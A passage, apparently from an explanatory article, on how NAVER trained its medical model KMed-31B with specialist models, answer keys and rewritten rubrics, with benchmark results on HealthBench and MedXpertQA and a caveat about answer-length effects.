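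NAVER's team therefore trained separate specialists, three with answer keys and one with rubrics, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. The version that reasons before answering had only two answer-key specialists. For the last part of the rubric training, a model rewrote each rubric using the specialist's current answers and reference answers from four other models. The version of KMed-31B that answers without reasoning first scored 41.9 on HealthBench Hard, up from 23.0, and 56.3 on MedXpertQA, up from 53.9. Training on all the rewards at once did slightly better on HealthBench Hard, at about 43.5, but lowered the MedXpertQA score to about 50.6. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the combined training started from a model that had already been trained on consultations.

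KMed-31B ranks first on HealthBench Hard by scores that aren't adjusted for answer length. Longer answers tend to meet more criteria, so some of its lead may come from length. On HealthBench Professional, which uses questions from clinicians, Claude Opus 5 scores 10 points higher than KMed-31B.
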